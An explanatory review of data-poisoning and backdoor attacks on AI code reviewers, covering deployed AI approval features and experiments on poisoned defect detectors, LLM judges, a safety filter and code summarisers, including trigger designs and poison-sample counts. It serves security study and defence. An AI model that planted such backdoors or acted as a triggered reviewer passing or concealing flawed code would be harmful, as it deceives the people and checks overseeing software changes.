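# Poisoned training data as an attack on AI code reviewers

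## What an AI code reviewer is and what it means to poison one

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An AI code reviewer is a model that reads a change to a program and reports flaws, recommends a verdict, or approves or blocks the change itself. An attacker who poisons a reviewer corrupts its training so that it lets flawed code through, ideally only when the code contains a cue that nobody else knows about. This attack matters more in practice now that some software companies let AI reviewers approve changes that no person reads.

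### Code review and pull requests

Programmers who share a codebase rarely edit the main copy directly. They prepare a change separately and open a pull request, which submits the change for review before anyone merges it into the main copy. A reviewer reads the changed lines, the title, the description and as much of the surrounding code as seems necessary, then comments, asks for revisions or approves. Many teams set their hosting platform to refuse a merge until automated tests pass and someone other than the author has approved. The required approval guards against mistakes or malice by a single programmer.

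The volume of code now strains this arrangement. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from GitHub, the code-hosting platform, showing that commits (saved sets of edits) rose from 1.4 billion a month in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, and that merged pull requests approached 130 million a month. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes submitted per developer rose 51% in a year and that the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. It attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents that write code.

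A security review produces a verdict on whether the change is safe to merge and a diagnosis of what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues score the two separately. The distinction also affects what a poisoning attack must achieve. An attacker needs only a false "safe" verdict if software acts on it. If a person reads the comments and decides, the attacker needs the reviewer to omit one particular flaw, which that person may still notice.

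### Three roles for an AI reviewer

The simplest AI code reviewer is a classifier, a model that reads a piece of code and either labels it flawed or sound or gives it a risk score that a threshold turns into a label. A language model can also write comments, point to specific lines and suggest repairs, while a person decides whether to merge the code. If the model instead acts as an agent, its own approval counts toward merging.

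Meta runs all three in one system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). When another AI has written the change, fixed rules first screen out sensitive areas, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law. A machine-learned score then estimates how likely the change is to cause an outage or similar incident, and only changes below a set risk level move to the last step, where a language model reads the code itself. The model can accept a change only if it assigns every part to a safe category, such as the removal of unused code, and reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. Accepted changes merge without required human review, after a delay in which someone can still object.

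By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Some of those merges did not depend on a model's judgement, because Meta exempts some purely mechanical edits from individual AI review once an engineer has vetted the tool that makes them. But one part of the company set the risk threshold for bot-written changes so loosely that it relies on the language model directly. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects low-risk changes to begin with, so we should expect much of that gap. The figures also come from everyday work, so they reflect accidents and provide very little evidence about sabotage.

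### How far AI approval reaches today

By early 2026, GitHub's assistant, Copilot, was doing more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Those reviews were advisory, because Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which did not count toward required approvals, according to an earlier version of GitHub's help page *Using Copilot code review*.

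On September 1, 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is a public preview and is off by default, so in most repositories Copilot still only comments. Administrators can turn it on for a whole enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and can restrict it to chosen file paths. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment alone does not satisfy any merge rule.

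Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a comparable feature in public beta. A team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. *Claude Approvals*, in the Claude Code Docs, warns administrators that where GitHub requires only one approval, Claude's can meet the requirement and the change can merge without human review. A policy can also require no human approvals, in which case a pull request from a bot can merge without anyone seeing it.

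Official settings understate how often AI approves code changes, though it is hard to tell by how much. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of his own startup, whose three-person engineering team was preparing for a security audit. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, 263 changes other than routine bot updates entered the main branch, each approved from an account other than its author's. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's GitHub account. The agent sometimes relayed Manji's decision and sometimes made its own, but he kept no record of which, and GitHub logged them all as ordinary approvals by a person. One small company's records can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a rule requiring "a second reviewer" can be formally satisfied by a model's approval.

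AI also increasingly both writes and reviews the code in a pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures that AI products leave. They identified 2.83 million pull requests from AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 208,145 cases the same product wrote and reviewed the code, although one product may run on several models. The counts are lower bounds because many agents leave no signature. People may also have reviewed the same changes. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent.

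An "AI reviewer" is no longer always a single model. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that Copilot now gives each change to between three and eight reviewers that work independently. The cheapest tier has four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them flag the same issue. The most thorough tier has eight, across three models, and a further reviewer that checks and combines their findings. A backdoor in one model would affect every reviewer that runs on that model, but not the reviewers that run on the others. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November a setting that lets Copilot assess the risk of each pull request and pick the tier, up to a maximum that administrators set.

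### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to those in the training examples. Language models are trained more than once. Pretraining comes first and uses very large general datasets, which typically include much public code. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller, chosen datasets, such as past code changes and reviewers' verdicts on them. A company that wants an AI reviewer seldom pretrains its own model, and instead fine-tunes an existing one or just gives it instructions.

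Poisoning works because training has no independent way to check whether the labels are correct. If enough examples label a certain kind of code "sound", the model's weights shift toward that verdict, whether or not the code is sound. Researchers measure the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, or as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples. A hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 but only 0.001% of a set of 10 million. An attack that requires a fixed rate therefore needs more poisoned examples as the training set grows, while one that requires a fixed count does not.

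For an attacker, the most useful result of poisoning is a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. The model otherwise acts normally. The trigger may be a fixed string, a coding pattern or some property of the context in which the code appears. A backdoor attack on a reviewer would have two stages, possibly months apart. The attacker first gets poisoned examples into the training data, then submits flawed code containing the trigger once the model is in use. Triggerless poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a whole category of input, for example by making it more likely to accept one class of flaw in anyone's code.

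An attacker may also skip the data and change the model's weights directly. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, then publish the altered copy. An adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it, can also carry a backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this model poisoning and classes it as a supply-chain attack.

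### Other ways a reviewer can fail

An AI reviewer can pass flawed code without having been poisoned. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the material under review, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. An adversarial input is code that an attacker has shaped, without including instructions, so that a properly trained model misjudges it. Reviewers also miss many flaws when no attacker is involved.

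Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they take place. They list data poisoning and backdoor poisoning for both classifiers and text generators, adversarial inputs (which they call "evasion") for classifiers, and indirect prompt injection for text generators. They leave out ordinary inaccuracy because it involves no adversary.

In practice the categories can look alike, because a trigger, a hidden instruction and a flaw written to evade detection all reach the reviewer inside a pull request. In principle, one could tell them apart by giving the same pull request to a second copy of the reviewer, trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. If the second copy also passes the flaw, the cause is an injection, an adversarial input or plain error. If it flags the flaw, and the first copy reliably passes that flaw only when the trigger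 is present, the cause is a backdoor.

The difference also affects who can defend against what. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the author of a pull request controls everything in it, including the title, comments, documentation and tests, so a careful reviewer trusts none of it. The reviewing system itself is trusted. A backdoor is inside that system, so rules about distrusting the contents of a pull request do not remove it.

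### Measuring a backdoor

Experiments on backdoors often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger.

Suppose a poisoned reviewer examines 1,000 flawed functions (self-contained pieces of a program). Without the trigger, it flags 600 and misses 400. Testers then add the trigger to every function, and 594 of the 600 previously flagged now pass. The attack success rate is 594 out of 600, or 99%. If the 400 missed earlier still pass, 994 flawed functions get through instead of 400.

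The denominator varies from study to study. Measured over all 1,000 functions, the rate would be 99.4%, but 400 of those functions would have passed without the poison. The backdoor accounts for the other 594. A rate near 100% can therefore reflect a modest gain if the reviewer was weak to start with.

Suppose the test also includes 1,000 sound functions without the trigger, and the reviewer correctly passes 900 of them. Together with the 600 flaws it caught, it has judged 1,500 of 2,000 functions correctly, a clean accuracy of 75%. If an unpoisoned copy also scores 75%, a buyer who tries the reviewer on ordinary code will see no sign of the poisoning. Attackers want both a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy.

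### The argument in six premises

The claim that poisoning is a serious threat to AI code review combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the whole. Six premises have to hold together:

1. Training can teach a code-judging model to pass flawed code on cue. General results on backdoors in language models make this plausible, but judging code is a task of its own.
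2. An attainable amount of poison is enough, and its effect survives later training. Developers often train a model further after the point at which an attacker could have reached it.
3. An attacker can get the poison into the training of a reviewer that somebody actually uses, through its data or its weights.
4. The backdoor gives the attacker something that cheaper methods do not. Prompt injection, adversarial inputs and the reviewer's ordinary misses all compete with it.
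5. Defenders fail to find it, either in the training data or in the finished model. This premise pulls against the second, since a larger dose of poison makes a stronger backdoor and leaves more to find.
6. No other check stops the flawed code. Tests, conventional scanning tools, a second model or a human reader might all catch what the poisoned reviewer let through, and how many of them remain depends on whether the reviewer comments or approves.

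## Experiments that trained code-judging models to pass flawed code

Most published attacks on code models poison models that write code. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues trained two code-completion models to suggest an insecure form of encryption. According to *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), this backdoor had no secret cue and activated whenever a programmer called an encryption function. Two attacks from 2024 were designed to make the poison harder to find. TrojanPuzzle placed the malicious part of each training sample outside the executable code. CodeBreaker used a language model to rewrite the malicious part so that it got past static analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of flaw without running it.

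Tran and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, to write flawed code whenever the programmer's own code followed a chosen formatting style, which served as the trigger. For one class of flaw, a failure to check input, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code in 95% of the cases with the trigger style. Its scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 6%. The attack assumes that the attacker does all of the fine-tuning and then publishes the model.

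These results show that fairly large models can learn to misbehave on a cue in code. They don't establish premise 1, because writing code and reviewing it are different tasks. A model writing code has many acceptable ways to continue a program, and an insecure one may look as plausible as the rest. For the attack to work on a reviewer, the model must be shown the flaw and still give the wrong answer.

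In other respects, a reviewer is easier to attack than a code-writing model. A poisoned reviewer only has to give one wrong verdict, while a poisoned writer has to produce working code with a particular vulnerability. The trigger is also easier to deliver to a reviewer. Tran and colleagues chose formatting as their trigger because outsiders can rarely control what a programmer types into a coding assistant, but an attacker who opens a pull request writes the code under review and can put the trigger in it.

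### Poisoned defect detectors

Li, Li and colleagues tested premise 1 most directly in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022; journal version 2024). Their attack, CodePoisoner, targeted defect detectors, which are classifiers that label a single function defective or non-defective. The functions came from Devign, a public dataset drawn from two open-source C projects, with 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 for testing. They fine-tuned one detector from CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and text, and trained the other, a simpler network called TextCNN, from scratch.

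Li and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training set, about 437 functions, by adding a trigger to each and setting its label to "non-defective". They compared four kinds of trigger: renamed identifiers, numbers rewritten as equivalent expressions, inserted statements with no effect, and short snippets that a language model wrote to fit the surrounding code.

A real defect is hard to recognise because the evidence may be a missing check or a wrong length many lines away, whereas the trigger is easy to recognise and always comes with the same label in the poisoned examples. The model can therefore quickly reduce its error on those examples by responding to the trigger and ignoring the rest of the function. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) call this shortcut learning in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. The shortcut works poorly when the trigger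 is already common in clean code. In one of their experiments, the attack's average success rate fell below 50% once 60% of the unpoisoned functions contained the trigger.

In the 2022 experiments, CodeBERT passed between 94.13% and 99.80% of the functions it had flagged before the trigger was added, depending on the kind of trigger. For TextCNN, the range was 89.38% to 100%. Poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean functions. The poisoned versions of CodeBERT scored between 62.79% and 63.75%, compared with 63.07% for the unpoisoned version. Each figure is an average of three runs.

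Li and colleagues use an unusual denominator for those success rates: every test function that the poisoned model labels defective. They add the trigger to each function and count how many labels flip. The set includes sound functions flagged by mistake, and the model makes many mistakes, since it is right only 63% of the time. The rates therefore measure how reliably the trigger reverses a verdict. They are a poor measure of what the attacker gains from the poison, which is the number of real flaws that the detector would otherwise have caught.

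### How much the weak baseline matters

CodeBERT's accuracy of 63% is low for a task with two possible answers. Ye and colleagues, who use the same dataset, report that 54.2% of its functions are defective and 45.8% are not. A program that gave every function the more common label would score about 54%, only about nine points below CodeBERT.

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added triggers to the defective test functions in Devign and gave them to a CodeBERT detector trained without poisoned examples. The detector passed between 51% and 63% of them, depending on the trigger, so an attacker can get more than half of these flaws through without poisoning any training data.

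A short calculation separates the flaws that the poison lets through from those the detector would have missed anyway. Suppose an unpoisoned detector passes a share *p* of flawed functions, and the backdoor makes it pass a share *s* of the rest. If the functions that passed before still pass, the total share passed is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*, of which the poison accounts for (1 − *p*)*s*. With *p* at 57% and *s* at 99%, nearly every flawed function passes, but the poison contributes only about 43 percentage points. If the detector missed just 10% of flaws without the poison, the poison would contribute 89 points at the same *s*.

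Because the baseline is weak, it is also unclear whether *s* would be as high against a competent reviewer. A detector that has learned little about real defects has little to outweigh the trigger, but a good one might detect the flaw so strongly that the trigger fails to change the result.

Some evidence comes from a related task, clone detection, in which a model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. CodeBERT does this well, with an F1 score (a measure of both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.91. When Li and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data, the trigger still flipped 96% to 100% of the model's "clone" verdicts.

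Lee and colleagues found the same with far less poison. Their unpoisoned clone detector gave the attacker's preferred answer on about 8% of the pairs with a trigger. After they poisoned between 0.13% and 0.23% of the training data at random, the average rose to between 79% and nearly 100%, depending on the trigger. With slightly less poison, the attack worked in some training runs and failed in others. A trigger can therefore override what a model learned, even if it learned the task well. But comparing two functions is a different skill from finding a flaw in one, so this result supports premise 1 only indirectly.

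### Later attacks on the same kind of detector

Later studies vary the trigger, the model and the choice of poisoned examples. AFRAIDOOR, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, adapts the trigger to each piece of code instead of using one fixed trigger. When Ye and colleagues re-ran it against CodeBERT defect detectors, it succeeded on 88.41% of inputs with 1% of the training data poisoned and on all inputs with 5% poisoned. Accuracy on code without the trigger stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's 63.61%.

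Their own attack creates its triggers by rewriting a common coding pattern as a rarer one that does the same thing, so the poisoned function contains no foreign name or useless statement. These triggers are harder for the model to learn. CodeBERT's attack success rate was 70.46% at 1% poisoning, 93.17% at 5% and 95.50% at 10%.

Ye and colleagues also attacked newer and larger models than CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters. At 10% poisoning, their triggers succeeded 95.50% of the time on CodeT5, which has 220 million parameters, and 96.45% of the time on a version of StarCoder with 3 billion. Within that range, larger models were no more resistant to the attack and no better at finding defects. Without poison, CodeT5 scored 60.50% and StarCoder 61.02%, both slightly below CodeBERT. The low baseline therefore can't be simply due to using an old, small model, and testing the backdoor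 on a competent detector probably requires a different dataset as well as a different model.

The 2025 study's rates are not precise to the two decimal places it reports. One trigger scores from 59% to 86% across the paper's experiments with the same model, dataset and 1% dose. Some weak triggers score as low as 6%, far below the share of flawed functions that an unpoisoned CodeBERT passes. The study therefore appears not to count functions that would have passed without the backdoor, which makes these rates closer to *s* than to the total.

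Lee and colleagues asked how much an attacker gains by choosing carefully which examples to poison. Their method ranks candidates by how strongly the trigger itself moves a model toward the wrong answer. When they poisoned 21 functions, or 0.1% of the Devign training set, the resulting detectors passed 61% to 93% of flawed functions containing a trigger. Those figures include the 51% to 63% of flawed functions that an unpoisoned model passes.

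With the baseline removed, the results vary much more between triggers. With the most effective trigger, the backdoor let through about 80% of the flaws that an unpoisoned detector would have caught. With the least effective, it let through about 8%, a gain of three percentage points, which is less than the variation between training runs. At 0.3% poisoning, careful selection did worse than random choice on one of the five kinds of trigger (72% against 84%). Clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the unpoisoned detector's 63.1% throughout.

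In all of these experiments, the attacker chooses the label as well as the code, so defective functions enter the training set marked as sound. Control over the labels is a strong assumption if the company training the reviewer assigns its own, because someone who only publishes code would then have no say in how it is labeled. The work on language models as judges tests how much control over the labels matters.

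### Language models as judges

In this literature, a judge is a language model that grades another model's text. It usually writes feedback and then gives a score, which makes it closer to a current AI reviewer than CodeBERT is. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge to score answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model to include the trigger in everything it wrote, then had the judge grade that model's answers to 80 questions. The second model stands in for an attacker who submits work for grading, much as a developer submits code in a pull request.

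The main experiments poisoned 10% of the judge's training data under three levels of access:

- With minimal access, the attacker posts text on the web and hopes that someone collects it for training. The attacker chooses the text but not its score, so the best available tactic is to put the trigger into answers good enough to earn a top score honestly.
- With partial access, the attacker is a dishonest annotator who supplies both the text and the score but can't choose which examples end up in the training set.
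- With full access, the attacker controls the text, the scores and the selection of examples. This level covers a poisoned model or adapter that the victim downloads.

Tong and colleagues tried three triggers at each level: a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure. The table gives the average score before and after poisoning.

| Attacker's access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
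|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

According to the paper's abstract, even the weakest attacker inflates scores by 20%. That figure matches the one-point rise on a five-point scale produced by the rare-word trigger. The other two triggers slightly lowered the score, and even with the rare word, only about one answer in 80 received the top mark. The share of answers receiving the top mark ranged from 10% to 85% with partial access and from 62.5% to 93.8% with full access.

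An attack's success therefore depends heavily on control over the scores. The attacker in CodePoisoner has roughly partial access, and the attacker who picks which functions to poison has something closer to full access. Both succeeded at high rates, but that is little reason to expect the same from someone who can only publish code and wait for a company to collect and label it.

Poisoning was also easier to notice in the judges than in the defect detectors. Tong and colleagues measured accuracy on clean answers as exact agreement with the scores of another model, GPT-4o-mini. The unpoisoned judge agreed 42.5% of the time, a weak baseline. After poisoning, agreement ranged from 23.8% to 55.0%. Some of that spread is chance, since there were only 80 questions, but a buyer who compared the worst of these judges with an unpoisoned one would have noticed a problem.

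In a second version of the experiment, the judge picked the better of two answers, and the attack worked under far fewer conditions. With full access and the rare word as the trigger, the judge's preference for the attacker's answer rose from 22.5% to 95.0%. The other two triggers reduced that preference, even with full access. Success with one trigger and one kind of judge evidently doesn't guarantee success with others.

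The headline result at a lower dose also assumes full access. The paper's main text reports that poisoning 1% of the training data raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6, which is the basis for the claim that the score tripled. A more detailed set of results in the appendix shows a rise from 2.03 to 4.54. The share of answers with the top score is 81.2% in one set of results and 76.3% in the other. Both sets show that 1% was enough to corrupt the scores, but they differ on whether the judge still looked normal. The main text describes a drop of about 5% in clean agreement, while the appendix shows it falling by half, from 45% to 22.5%.

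The trigger also worked outside the answer, though less often. With full access and 10% of the training data poisoned, it produced a top score 93.75% of the time when placed in the answer, 67.5% in the grading instructions and 60% in the question. In code review, the answer would correspond to the changed code, the question to the description of the change, and the grading instructions to the reviewer's own instructions. An attacker who opens a pull request controls the code and the description.

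### A safety filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict

In one case study, Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a safety filter, a language model with 1 billion parameters that labels prompts safe or unsafe. The filter resembles an approving reviewer more closely than the scoring judges do, because software can act directly on its verdict. Unlike the defect detectors, it was accurate on clean inputs, scoring 92.72% before poisoning and 92.74% after.

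The paper gives different figures for how often the poisoned filter classified unsafe prompts as safe: 89% in the abstract, and 82.9% and 83.9% in separate passages of the body. The figure in the detailed results is 82.87%, which rounds to 82.9% and is the safest to use. The rate before poisoning was 45.03%, so the backdoor raised it by about 38 percentage points.

A starting attack success rate of 45% is odd for a filter that is right 93% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Tong and colleagues define attack success as the share of all outputs that match the attacker's target, whether or not the output is correct. If they used that definition here, some of the 45% may come from prompts that really were safe, and the attacker's gain on unsafe prompts would be hard to calculate from the published numbers. Still, among these studies, the filter is the best example of a competent language model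 that gives wrong yes-or-no verdicts when triggered while keeping its ordinary accuracy.

Tong and colleagues got a similar result with another system that did not judge code, a model that ranks search results by relevance. After they poisoned 10% of its training passages, the model put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 test queries.

### What carries over to current reviewers

None of these experiments poisoned a current agentic reviewer, meaning a large model that opens files, reasons about a change, writes comments and submits a verdict. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models in this group of papers, but it attacks reasoning models through the prompt, without changing their training data or weights, so it provides no evidence for premise 1. That premise therefore has to be inferred from results on judges, poisoned code writers and older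 classifiers.

These experiments are strong evidence that training on wrong labels can tie an AI code reviewer's verdict to a cue. This happened in a simple network, in three pretrained code models of different designs, and in chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning also worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters, though those models were trained to write code rather than judge it. Nothing in these results suggests that larger models are immune. A company that fine-tunes its own reviewer on labelled code changes should assume that someone who controls enough of those labels could plant a backdoor.

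It is strongest for the classifiers that some companies still use inside larger review systems. The machine-learned risk score in Meta's RADAR does a similar job to a CodeBERT detector. But a backdoor there would matter less than one in a reviewer working alone, because a falsely low score would only send the change on to the language model.

The success rates don't generalize to other settings because they depend on the dataset, the trigger, the share of training data poisoned and which examples are counted. Even within a single paper, the same attack's success rate can vary by more than 20 percentage points between experiments. The defect detectors also missed so many flaws without poisoning that their results can't show how often a trigger would make a reviewer miss flaws it normally catches. Lee and colleagues tested only CodeBERT and CodeT5, and they say their method's advantage remains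 unverified on substantially larger code models.

Defect detectors and code reviewers also differ in their inputs. A defect detector reads a single function, so the trigger is a noticeable part of its input. A reviewer may read several files, a description and test results, and an agent may never open the file that contains the trigger. The results for the judge models suggest that a longer input is not a complete defence. Their prompts contained a question, grading instructions and an answer, and a trigger in any one of these still worked more often than not.

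An attacker who submits a real pull request also usually needs the code containing the trigger to compile and pass the project's tests. Li and colleagues did not apply this restriction. They allowed their changes to alter what a function does, because nobody runs the code in a training set. The triggers in the two later studies meet the requirement because they preserve the program's behaviour, but they succeeded less consistently at low doses.

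The greatest uncertainty is how reasoning affects the attack. A classifier maps code directly to a label, so the poison only has to change that mapping. A current reviewer may work through the change first and write down the flaw before reaching a verdict. To succeed, the backdoor must either stop the model from finding the flaw or make it approve the change anyway. Experiments on defect detectors can't show which of these happens because the detectors produce no explanation.

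The judges come closer, since they write feedback before they give a score. In the full-access experiments, however, Tong and colleagues changed only the scores in the poisoned examples, not the feedback. A judge trained on such examples could in principle criticise an answer and then give it the top score. If a code reviewer had the same fault, software that acted on its verdict would accept the flawed code, but a person who read its comments might still notice the flaw.

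## How many poisoned examples are needed, and whether later training removes the effect

The attacks on detectors and judges poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of a training set. An attacker might manage that when a company fine-tunes a reviewer on a few thousand past reviews, but even 0.1% of the text used to train a large language model is an enormous amount. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples, and on whether the effect survives later training on data the attacker can't alter.

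### Why percentages made large models look safe

Many earlier studies of poisoned language models never varied the mix of clean and poisoned data. If the training set stays the same size, the share of poison and the number of poisoned examples rise together, so researchers can't tell which of them matters. Researchers often reported only the share. They could reasonably argue that every clean example pulls the model back toward normal behaviour, so more clean data ought to dilute the poison.

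If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest models would be the safest, since developers train them on the most text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. If an attack required 0.1% of the tokens, and each poisoned document held about 1,680 of them, the attacker would have to plant roughly 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger.

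### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effects of clean data and model size. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

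The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough for the text to be visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200. With 100 documents, no model learned the backdoor.

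At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than twenty times smaller.

A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no evidence against the rule that gibberish follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

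The team then tried a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, on an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. A model trains on batches of examples and adjusts its weights after each batch. When the team put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate adjustments, so some of the poisoned examples are wasted when many share a batch.

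### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning results are more directly relevant to reviewers that companies build themselves. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and whether the model learned the backdoor still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples.

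The German experiment was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs shows how little the amount of clean data mattered. If *n* is the size of the training set and *k* the number of poisoned examples, the success rate is roughly (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*k*. As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 100%, whatever *n* is. The published coefficients are too coarse to predict exact counts, and the team warns that other formulas would fit about as well. Taken at face value, though, the formula implies that a training set 100 times larger needs only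 about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach 80% success.

The developer's settings had a much larger effect. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. On the 1,000-example set, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. A count from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the count elsewhere, even for the same model and behaviour.

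### Poisoned summaries of code changes

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated how few poisoned examples are enough to backdoor models that summarise code in plain language. Some review products use these models to write the description at the top of a pull request, and a human reviewer may rely on it to decide whether a change is safe and does what it should. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flaw that lets a customer redeem a valuable coupon several times. A defect detector may miss the flaw because nothing in the code looks broken, but a good summary could reveal it. A poisoned summariser could leave it out, and the reviewer might then merge the change without looking further.

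The team fine-tuned three small code models on Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a public dataset that pairs functions with their programmers' descriptions. Each poisoned example paired a function containing a trigger with a sentence the attacker chose. The team counted the attack as successful only if the model reproduced that sentence exactly. An unpoisoned model would almost never do so by chance, so these results don't have the baseline problem that complicates the work on defect detectors.

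Wang and colleagues used 20 poisoned examples in their tests on large datasets because half of the repositories in CodeSearchNet supply at least 20 functions, so a single compromised repository could plausibly contribute that many.

The paper's abstract reports that 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451, or 0.004%, implanted backdoors. But in the detailed results for that dataset, which cover two models and three kinds of trigger, the success rate was 14.1% in one case and below 3% in the other five. The claim of more than 80% success comes from a smaller training set of 300,000 functions, on which one trigger worked 82.9% of the time on the model CodeT5 and 61.1% on its successor, CodeT5+. A third model, PLBART, never learned the backdoor on any training set of 100,000 functions or more.

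For CodeT5 and that trigger, adding 50% more clean data cut the success rate from 83% to about 2%. The reason is probably that 20 examples are close to the minimum for this task, where small differences in training determine whether the backdoor forms at all, rather than that the fixed-count rule is wrong. With only 10,000 functions, success in most cases jumped from zero to above 80% as the poison count rose from three to nine. The minimum therefore grew from fewer than ten examples to more than 20 while the dataset grew about 45-fold. "Near-constant", the term in the title of Souly and colleagues' paper, describes this better than "constant".

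Batch size also made a large difference. With ten poisoned functions among 10,000, the attack's average success rate fell from above 80% when the model trained on one function at a time to below 5% with batches of 32. A poisoned function processed alone gets its own weight update, while one in a batch of 32 usually shares the update with 31 clean functions.

Most of the headline results used a batch size of one, the setting most favourable to the attacker. Larger batches are an uncertain defence because they also mean fewer adjustments to the model in total, and the models in these experiments became worse at their ordinary work. PLBART scored 18.3 on a standard measure of summary quality after clean training at a batch size of one, but only 2.7 with batches of 32. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model learning less of everything. When Souly and colleagues trained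 Llama with batches of 32, a version with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 still complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger.

The experiment also made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. A fixed sentence unrelated to the code would look odd to anyone who compared the two. To mislead a careful reviewer, the summary would have to describe the rest of the change accurately and omit one flaw, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

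### How the task changes the count

Other recent experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely between experiments. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used input length as the trigger, reports an average success rate of about 91% with 90 poisoned examples.

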